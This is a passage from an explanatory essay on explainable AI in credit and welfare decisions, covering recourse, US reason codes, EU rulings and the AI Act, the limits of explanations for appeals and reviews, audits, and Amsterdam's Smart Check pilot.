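Our applicant's counterfactual explanation is true, but it doesn't help her get a loan because she can't undo a missed payment. She wants recourse, a change she can make to get a better decision. Górski (2026) illustrates the difference in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. A man might learn that the bank would have approved him if he were 50 or younger, which he can't change, or that it would approve him if he cancelled his credit cards.

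To look for recourse, the lender can search for changes that would lead to approval, holding fixed whatever the person can't change. For our applicant, this search finds nothing, because the model rejects every combination of features that includes a missed payment. The lender should tell her this, or she might spend years building up a credit history for no benefit. If the model counted only recent missed payments, the lender could tell her when hers would stop counting.

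Recourse can be bad advice even when a person is able to act on it. Cancelling a credit card might raise a loan applicant's score without making him more likely to repay, and the lender might retrain its model before he applies again. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe recourse as changing both the decision and the true outcome, so that the person gets the loan and repays it.

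Recourse differs from contestability, which is a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. An explanation meant for recourse treats the refusal as correct and describes what the applicant should change. If the missed payment was the bank's clerical error, she needs the lender to correct its record and doesn't need to change anything about herself.

### Reason codes in the United States

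US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not to offer recourse. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she didn't reach the passing score isn't enough. Lenders usually meet this duty with reason codes, short standard phrases that each correspond to one or more features. The regulation's sample form includes "Limited credit experience" and "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others".

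The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A reason code therefore contains less information than a counterfactual explanation. An applicant who is told only "limited credit experience" can't know how much experience would be enough, or whether more would change the decision.

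The code for delinquent obligations is correct for our applicant. But suppose the lender picks two codes by Shapley value, using the reference applicant who scored 80. Our applicant's short credit history contributed −10 in that comparison, so the notice would also list limited credit experience, and she could easily mistake this for advice to wait.

In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance on applying these rules to complex algorithms. The Bureau said that a lender can't use its model's complexity to excuse vague or inaccurate reasons, and can't simply tick the closest phrase on the sample form. It withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal didn't change the statute or the regulation, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, but they no longer have the Bureau's official interpretation of how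 that requirement applies to black-box models.

If the lender relied on a credit report, another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute mistakes in it. If the report wrongly lists a missed payment, these rights may help her more than the reason code, although she can use the code to decide which part of the report to check.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

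In the European Union, the main source of rights is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the person can still express a point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

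Two credit cases show what these provisions mean in practice. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU, 2023) decided one about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

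If the CJEU had accepted this argument, she might have had nobody to ask, because the lender made the final decision and only SCHUFA had the information. The CJEU held instead that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Engineers have good reason to distinguish a score from a refusal, but under Article 22 a lender and a scoring company can't use that distinction to avoid giving the applicant an explanation.

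The other case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract that cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that contradicted the assessment by suggesting her credit was very good.

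An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the affected woman should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the exact intervals behind those values. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that the woman could check all this.

The CJEU instead held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

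This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but it could include more than the nearest approved case. For our applicant, the lender could report that she would have scored 60 without the missed payment, 20 with a lower income and 50 with a longer history. She could then see what mattered and what didn't. The Court didn't make this format compulsory, but its press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that it "could in particular be appropriate".

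The judgment also limits companies' ability to withhold information as a trade secret. A company that considers the information secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

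### The consumer credit directive and the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives lenders a reason to have an employee approve each refusal. Such approval will be less useful to them under the EU's new consumer credit directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. Górski points out that the directive's Article 18(8) applies whenever assessing a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data.

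The consumer can then ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. An assessment based on a wrongly recorded missed payment doesn't meet that requirement, even if the model works well.

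Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the "high-risk" systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those used for credit scoring. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

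The start date of this right is less clear. An amendment in July 2026 postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to systems like credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the amendment doesn't seem to have postponed it.

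A lender could still argue that the right has no effect yet, and a court may have to settle the question. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. If no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. An affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems listed in the annex, and that legislators could have named it if they had wanted to postpone it.

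Górski thinks the question hardly matters for lending, because he reads Article 86 as not covering credit scoring. The article applies only "to the extent that" EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the consumer credit directive provides one. He is probably right about our applicant, but the quoted phrase suggests that Article 86 still applies where other EU law leaves gaps. For example, the directive protects only consumers. If a self-employed plumber applies for a business loan and an employee makes the final decision with help from a score, he may fall outside both the directive and Article 22, but Article 86 might cover him.

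### Why a suspicious explanation doesn't prove an error

None of these laws guarantees that an explanation will help a person challenge a decision successfully. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a conflict between an explanation and common sense proves much less than it seems to. Many researchers have assumed that a person can use such a conflict to show that the model made a mistake.

They judge a refusal by the lender's own standards. The lender has a cutoff, such as a 50% chance of repayment, and the model estimates each person's chance. They call a decision wrong if the person's true chance, given the features the lender uses, is on the other side of the cutoff from the estimate. They then ask whether an explanation, together with a correct rule of thumb, can establish that a decision is wrong.

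One example uses a decision tree trained on 800 German loans. The tree rejected a person's request to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Common sense suggests that requests this similar should get the same decision. If so, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal.

We can see how this happens in a one-feature model adapted from their proof. Suppose a person's true chance of repayment is *x*, the cutoff is 0.5, and the model estimates the chance as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5. A person at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the lender correctly refuses. Another at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52, and the lender wrongly approves. The first person would learn about the second from a counterfactual explanation, and she would be right to find the difference suspicious, even though the lender's only mistake was approving the second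 person.

The same problem affects LIME. Suppose LIME reports that a higher income lowers a man's estimated chance of repayment, when he knows that in his situation it should raise that chance. If the linear fit is good enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for at least one person whose case is near his, but the decisions near his case could all still be right. For instance, a model that outputs 2 − 2*x* has the wrong slope, but at *x* = 0.6 its estimate is 0.8 and the true chance is 0.6, both above the cutoff.

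The condition about the fit is also hard to meet. Freiesleben and colleagues require the average squared error of LIME's linear model to be smaller than the variance that the feature's own term contributes. For the best-fitting linear model with independent features, this requires an R-squared above 0.5. Linear LIME's average R-squared was well below 0.5 on some of the datasets that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested, so a typical explanation on those datasets couldn't prove even a nearby error.

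Anchors can also conflict with a rule of thumb that certain facts are enough to justify approval. If the model refuses nearly everyone who meets an anchor's conditions, and enough of those people have the facts that should guarantee approval, some of the refusals must be wrong, though not necessarily the applicant's own.

The proofs are simple, and I see no way around them for explanations combined only with rules of thumb. This problem differs from the earlier one, that an explanation can be uninformative about the model. Even somebody who knew the whole model could still have this problem, because the missing information is about the world.

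An error somewhere nearby is still worth knowing about. In the German example, one of two decisions is wrong and the applicant's is one of the two, which seems like a good reason to ask a person to review the case. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such errors can be a starting point, but call them a very weak signal because most models make mistakes somewhere. Their tree was particularly bad. It was right on 68% of held-out loans, while approving every loan would have been right on about 70%. An applicant who learned that would have a better argument against using the model than any of these explanations could give her.

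### Evidence that can justify reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence: wrong feature values, relevant facts that the model ignored, and disagreement between equally good models. They think each can oblige a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The case for wrong feature values is by far the strongest.

**Wrong feature values.** Suppose our applicant proves that she never missed a payment. The lender runs the model on the corrected record, gets a score of 60 and has to approve her. To refuse, it would have to argue that a model it uses every day is wrong about people like her, which would be awkward. To appeal this way, people need to see the data the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues also want them to be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

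A counterfactual explanation can help a person show that a decision was wrong if she also has evidence of an error in her record. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "If you had not missed a payment, we would have approved you," when her bank statement shows that she paid on time. The explanation shows that the model would have approved her with a corrected record, and the bank statement shows that the correction is true. She needs both, because the explanation alone doesn't show that the record is wrong, and many errors make no difference to the decision.

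A model uses only the features it receives. Our applicant may have missed the payment because she was in hospital, or she may have a guarantor, but the lending model has no feature for either fact. Even if the record is accurate and the model is as good as its three features allow, the decision may change once somebody considers other facts. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that taking more facts into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the model makes the best possible use of them.

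As stated, the theorem is true for a cutoff of 50% but not for every cutoff. Suppose a lender requires more than an 80% chance of repayment. It has 100 applicants who look the same, 85 of whom would repay, so it approves them all. Then it learns a new fact that divides them into 50 who would all repay and 50 of whom only 35 would. It still approves the first group but now refuses the second.

| | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers refused | Total errors | Weighted cost |
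|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new fact | 15 | 0 | 15 | 60 |
| With the new fact | 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The number of errors more than doubles. But an 80% cutoff makes sense only if approving a defaulter is about four times as bad as refusing a good borrower. The last column weights the errors this way, and by that measure the new fact helps. We can therefore repair the theorem, and keep its main idea, by weighting errors by how bad they are instead of counting them equally.

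A harder problem is that the theorem assumes the lender learns the new fact about everybody. In an appeal, people mention a guarantor if they have one but don't mention a second loan. The lender also usually has no model of how much a hospital stay should change the estimate, so the applicant has to persuade a person. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account works best when both sides want the correct decision. They leave open who should supply and judge the evidence in other cases.

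Suppose the lender's training process could just as easily have produced any of 100 equally accurate models, 60 of which refuse the applicant and 40 of which approve her. The 60 are wrong if she should be approved, and the 40 are wrong if she should be refused, so a model drawn at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, this chance is at least the smaller of the share of models that refuse and the share that approve.

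However, this is the chance of an error before anybody knows what the lender's model decided, and she already knows that it refused her. If refusal is the right decision, the 40 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her, and the theorem gives her no reason to think that her refusal was a mistake. The 60–40 split in favour of refusal doesn't prove that she should get the loan, but it does show that the result depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for the lender to collect more information before it refuses her.

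The two equally accurate models from the section on readable models raise the same issue, since Model A refuses her and Model B approves her. Of the 10 past borrowers with a missed payment and a high income, 5 repaid. If the lender requires at least a 60% chance of repayment, the records support Model A's refusal, though 10 loans are very little evidence. If it accepts 40%, they support Model B's approval. The disagreement therefore gives her grounds to ask for a review and to ask what chance of repayment the lender requires, but I don't think it justifies demanding a reversal.

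### What the law already provides for an appeal

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all of this evidence, but the law supports some parts of that claim much better than others.

The right to check one's data is firmly established. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU based it on the opening words of Article 15(1), separately from the right to an explanation, and linked it to the right to have mistakes corrected. The right to express a point of view, in Article 22(3), lets people raise neglected facts but doesn't set how much weight the lender must give them.

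The Court's remark about variations in the data offers some support for testing alternative inputs, but a lender could satisfy it by choosing a few variations itself rather than letting the applicant choose. Lenders also have reasons to limit such tests. Eight queries would reveal every score in our small lending model, and a dishonest applicant could use them to find out what to lie about. Freiesleben and colleagues base their argument about conflicting models on a more general statement in the GDPR's preamble that organisations should minimize the risk of errors. Neither judgment mentions equally good alternative models.

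The Court suggested that information about variations could be sufficient to make an explanation transparent and intelligible. This is compatible with the paper's main argument that counterfactual explanations are insufficient, because that argument is about whether an explanation justifies reversing a decision. A lender could meet the Court's standard with an explanation that gives the applicant no argument for a reversal.

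Some conflict remains, because the CJEU also said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision effectively. That suggests lenders should choose variations that help with an appeal. Telling our applicant that she would have scored 60 without the missed payment directs her to the one entry worth checking. A variation in her age or postcode might be just as true without helping her appeal.

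Providing all the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend would be expensive, because the lender would have to train and check many models and respond to every new fact that applicants submit. They reply that if a lender can't support appeals properly, automating the decision may be questionable. That seems reasonable for mortgages, but less so for a €10-a-month phone contract.

### Górski's case for justification

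Górski objects to technical explanations more broadly, arguing that they mostly serve developers. He says that giving them to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the law while the consumer learns nothing useful. He cites studies, including his own, in which lawyers didn't know how to interpret the output of tools like LIME and SHAP. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but the tools gave them text with some passages highlighted.

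He wants lenders to justify their decisions instead. He compares them to judges, who give reasons that others can assess rather than describe the mental process that led to a ruling. A judge who consults an expert can't simply write that the expert decided the case, even if judges rarely disagree with experts in practice. Similarly, a bank shouldn't be able to answer a complaint by citing a score it bought. It should set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

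A justification for our applicant might read: "We refuse applicants with a missed payment because only 8 of 21 such borrowers repaid their loans. Our records show that you missed one." As before, she could check whether the record is true. She could also challenge the argument, for example by pointing out that 5 of the 10 borrowers with a missed payment and a high income repaid. A list of feature scores would not let her challenge the lender's reasoning, because the scores describe how the model treats missed payments, not why the lender thinks it should treat them that way.

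The danger is that a lender can write a good justification for a decision it made for some other reason. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to keep the drafts accurate. He recognises that language models can make things up. A fluent letter that misdescribes the model would be worse for the applicant than a confusing chart, because she would be less likely to question it.

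Justifications can also make it easier to keep a model secret. As Górski notes, US courts accepted that the workings of COMPAS could stay private in a case where the judge had separate reasons for the decision. If the score also influenced the judge, those reasons did not fully explain the decision.

For this reason, a justification can't replace a faithful explanation. The CJEU also rules this out, because it entitles the applicant to the principles "actually applied". A lender that refuses her because of a missed payment can't defend the refusal by citing her short credit history. Górski's criticism applies more strongly to formulas and lists of weights than to counterfactual explanations, which are technical in origin but need no training to read. His evidence comes mainly from lawyers, and borrowers may react differently.

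A lender could reasonably give our applicant both. It would tell her that she was refused because of the missed payment and that nothing else she could change would have helped. It would also show her the record and explain why it thinks a missed payment is a good enough reason to refuse somebody with a high income. If it can't explain that, it should probably reconsider the rule.

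## Using explanations in staff review and outside audit

A lender might show an explanation to the refused applicant, and also to an employee who checks the model's decisions before they take effect and has to notice when one is wrong. A regulator or journalist might also use explanations to check the lender, which requires noticing when the whole system is wrong.

### When a review improves on the model

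Suppose the lender's model decides 1,000 applications and gets 850 right, the same rate as on its held-out loans. An employee reviews every decision and can overturn it. Because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 850 to 150, the review improves accuracy only if the employee is more than 5.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

Here is how explanations might affect the review, with invented figures:

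| | Right decisions overturned | Wrong decisions overturned | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Reviewer without explanations | 85 (10%) | 30 (20%) | 795 |
| Reviewer with explanations | 34 (4%) | 15 (10%) | 831 |

In this example, the explanations raise the number of correct decisions by 36 but halve the number of the model's errors that the reviewer catches. The lender hired the reviewer to catch errors, and it would get more decisions right without a reviewer. If it looked only at the gain in accuracy, it would think the explanations had worked.

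*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI output, or delegating decisions to an AI system when that is inappropriate. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. An experiment has to measure both, because an explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

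### Experiments with people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw its coefficients. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at guessing what the model would predict. But people who saw the coefficients were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause.

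Being able to predict what a model will do is therefore different from knowing when it is wrong. In the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the students who did well with anchors were only predicting what the model would do.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested error-catching more directly. They used AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering law school admission test questions. AI advice helped, but adding explanations didn't help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

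*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, provides the broadest evidence. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Providing explanations made no significant difference. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the systems tested were mostly weaker than those in use now. If the pattern holds, reviewers will find it harder to improve on AI decisions as models get better.

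An average result can hide cases where explanations help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an experiment in which causal explanations helped participants recognize that an AI was unreliable when it was wrong. But when the AI's decision was right and its explanation was flawed, most people tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. Misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than mistakes in text, and people were most likely to question the decision when the text and the visual cues conflicted.

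Explanations written in fluent prose are a particular risk. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations that seem plausible, without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes giving supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, because the greater danger then is that the user ignores good advice. This seems sensible, but it requires software that can measure how much a user trusts it, and it doesn't suit a reviewer who trusts the model too much.

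One alternative is cognitive forcing, which makes people consider the evidence for themselves. For example, the lender could hide the model's decision until the employee has recorded a provisional one. This takes longer, and the employee can still switch to the model's decision afterwards, but the lender can see how often that happens. It could also mix in old applications it knows the model got wrong, and count how many of them reviewers catch with and without explanations. That would be better evidence of whether explanations help than asking staff if they find them useful.

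### An unfavourable ruling with an explanation

Explanations can also discourage people affected by a decision from looking for errors in it. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which researchers from two Dublin universities asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

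| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

The researchers see this as good news for courts, because explanations made the process seem fairer. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. People have an interest in being treated with respect, and a court that explains its decisions may keep some of them from filing a hopeless appeal.

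But the ruling was imaginary, so the experiment couldn't show whether explanations discourage appeals from people with weak cases or from people with strong ones. Suppose 100 people lose in court and 20 of the rulings are wrong. If 60% of people appeal whether or not the ruling is right, the courts re-examine 12 of the wrong rulings. If an explanation lowers the rate to 45% for everybody, they re-examine only 9. There are 12 fewer appeals against correct rulings, but 3 more people are left with a wrong ruling.

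If an explanation helped people judge their own rulings, they would appeal correct rulings less often and wrong ones more often. A general explanation of how the AI works can't do this, because everyone who loses gets the same one. Yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the particular result. Much of the effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on people learning anything about their own case.

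The effect on real appeals could be smaller. Even with an explanation, the average answer stayed above the middle of the scale, and people can state an intention without acting on it. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted handling affected an individual in a real UK justice matter. Until there is one, a court shouldn't treat a fall in appeals as a sign that its decisions have improved.

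### Explanations from an interested party

A developer looking for a fault in a model wants the explanation to reveal it, but a lender answering a complaint may not. Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the second situation an adversarial context. They assume that the provider wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the affected person nor an examiner can contest.

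They argue that post-hoc methods give such a provider enough freedom to get both. An explanation can only cover the model's inputs, so it leaves out much of what a person would want to discuss, such as the hospital stay that made our applicant miss a payment. Even for those inputs, no single explanation is the true one. The provider chooses the method, the reference and the settings, so it can change the reasons given without tampering with anything.

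For example, the lender could calculate our applicant's SHAP values against other refused applicants. Her missed payment would again get a value of 0, and the explanation would give her nothing to dispute.

A dishonest provider can go further. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), describes research showing that biased models can have harmless-looking explanations.

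A regulator could limit the provider's freedom to choose how explanations are produced by fixing the method, reference population and settings before any complaint arrives. The fixed choice might still suit some lenders, but they couldn't change it from one applicant to the next. Readable models such as decision trees also help, because each case follows only one path through a given tree.

Bordt and colleagues' argument is weaker against statements that somebody can check. For example, running the model once shows whether "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you" is true. A lender could still pick the least embarrassing of several true statements. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, makes the broader claim that disputing a LIME or SHAP explanation means disputing an approximation and not the model. That is a fair criticism of LIME, but exact SHAP values are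 calculated from the model's own outputs. The problem with SHAP values is that the person disputing them didn't choose the comparison used to calculate them.

### What each kind of access shows an auditor

If an outside auditor wants to know whether the lender treats people properly, what they can find out depends on what the lender hands over.

| The auditor gets | What it can show | What it leaves open |
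|---|---|---|
| The lender's explanations | Which reasons the lender gives | Whether other choices would give other reasons |
| The ability to run the model | That the model refuses everyone with a missed payment | Whether those people would have repaid |
| Training data and code | Where the rule came from, and which loans a clerk recorded wrongly | How the model performs on new applicants |
| Outcomes, with each person's group | How often the model is wrong, and about whom | Why |

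The auditor can test the lender's explanations by running the model. If the lender cites our applicant's short credit history as a reason in a notice, the auditor can change it to a long one and see that her score stays at 50. The auditor should also rerun some logged decisions to check that the lender has supplied the model it actually uses.

An auditor who can run the model can produce explanations without relying on the lender's choices. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes calculating SHAP values for many people and training a second model to predict each person's group from those values alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first model's explanations differ between the groups. This can happen even when approval rates are equal, because one feature may lower a group's scores while another raises them by the same amount.

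The test is very strict, though. If one group has higher incomes on average, its SHAP values for income will differ too, even if the model treats every dollar the same. Popoola and Sheppard's definition avoids this by comparing only people who are alike in the relevant features:

P(*E* | *X*<sub>rel</sub> = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*E* | *X*<sub>rel</sub> = *x*, *A* = *b*)

Here *E* is the explanation, *X*<sub>rel</sub> is the set of features relevant to the task, and *A* is the person's group. Somebody has to decide which features are relevant, and a lender that can declare postcodes relevant can excuse many differences between groups. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that no post-hoc method can certify this kind of fairness, because doing so requires causal assumptions that data about existing people can't confirm.

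A simpler problem with tests of outcomes is that groups can be small. If a model wrongly flags 5 people in a group of 50, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* therefore recommends stating the smallest disparity that an audit could have detected in each group. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether an audit found no bias just because it included too few people.

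An auditor may also need to look beyond the model, because employees can choose unfairly among the cases it flags even if the model itself is fair. Algorithm Audit, a European organisation that tests for bias, used data on migration background from the national statistics office to examine a Dutch process for checking student grants. It studied the risk profile, the manual selection of cases, how far staff followed the algorithm's prediction, and who later objected.

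### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave outsiders unusually good access to Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, so a wrong flag can harm applicants even if they eventually get the benefit. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports audited the model and covered it with two other news organisations in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

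The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which gives each feature its own readable curve. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56.

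According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to stop staff from trusting the model too much.

Lighthouse Reports published error rates for the original model. The city had decided to equalize the measure in the second row so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

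| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last looks worse for Dutch ones. The measures conflict because the two groups have different base rates. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were labelled worth investigating. Staff assigned those labels using their own judgment, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so part of the difference in base rates may itself be bias.

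The gap was bigger between Western and non-Western nationalities. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag somebody with a non-Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. When the city tested its caseworkers the same way, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training examples. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved an investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. On the same test data, the gap between nationalities nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked, grew.

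The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation.

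In its own, more favorable summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city states that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is easier to check because it published the underlying counts, while the city's summary gives no figures. However, Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

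Both accounts of bias could be right. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 15% of the time. The real group sizes and rates may give a different answer, but a pilot of this size can easily show a worrying gap that is too small to rule out chance.

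In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also argued that the city hadn't shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. Some of the team wanted another year of testing, but the city went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

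### What the readable model contributed

The city presented the model's variables to the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients. The council objected to the use of year of birth, and the city removed age before the pilot. The council needed only a list of the variables to make this objection, and the city could have published such a list for a black-box model too. Journalists could also make up an applicant and see how the model would score them.

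The curves couldn't have revealed the bias by nationality, because nationality wasn't a feature. The gap came from how the 15 features combined in real people's lives, so finding it required outcomes for each group. Being able to read the model didn't explain why the bias reversed, either. Lighthouse Reports had the model itself and still found it hard to identify why it performed worse in the pilot.

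The training data gave an earlier warning about the number of flags. More than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. If the scores were accurate probabilities for an evenly divided group, and the true share among new applicants was 7%, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a chance of about 9%:

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096, and 0.096 / 1.096 ≈ 0.09

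The cutoff was therefore probably far too low, as Lighthouse Reports also concluded. Someone could have worked this out before the pilot without looking at any curves.

Most of what was found in this case came from testing outcomes, which uncovered the first bias, the caseworkers' bias and the new pattern in the pilot. But this method has a serious weakness. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that it's only really possible to establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam partly got around this by having experts re-examine old applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The corrected model passed that test and then showed new biases in the pilot, so such a test is worth running but doesn't replace monitoring.

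Neither kind of evidence could answer the council's main objection, that processing everybody's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The objection concerned what the city should do, and it would have applied even to a perfectly accurate and readable model.

### The records to keep

Lighthouse Reports could audit Smart Check because Amsterdam had kept its models, code and test data. In an earlier investigation of another city, it had spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this was a first.

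The journalists had to trust the city, which could have sent false numbers, although they saw no sign that it had. The city also couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data, a problem it could have prevented by saving a list of the cases in each set. Some of its new results didn't quite match its published ones.

A lender that wanted to be able to account for our applicant's refusal would keep:

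- the version of the model and the cutoff it used that day;
- the value of each feature, where it came from and when somebody last checked it;
- the explanation it gave her, with the method, reference and settings behind it;
- what the reviewer saw, whether they agreed with the model, and their reasons;
- any appeal, its result, and the correction if the record was wrong.

It would also keep its test results for each group, the number of people in each group, and the caseworkers' results if they did the job before. The date on each feature value matters because a model can work exactly as designed and still treat someone wrongly if the city hasn't updated its data. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, gives the example of somebody who once had too much money to qualify for benefits but no longer does.

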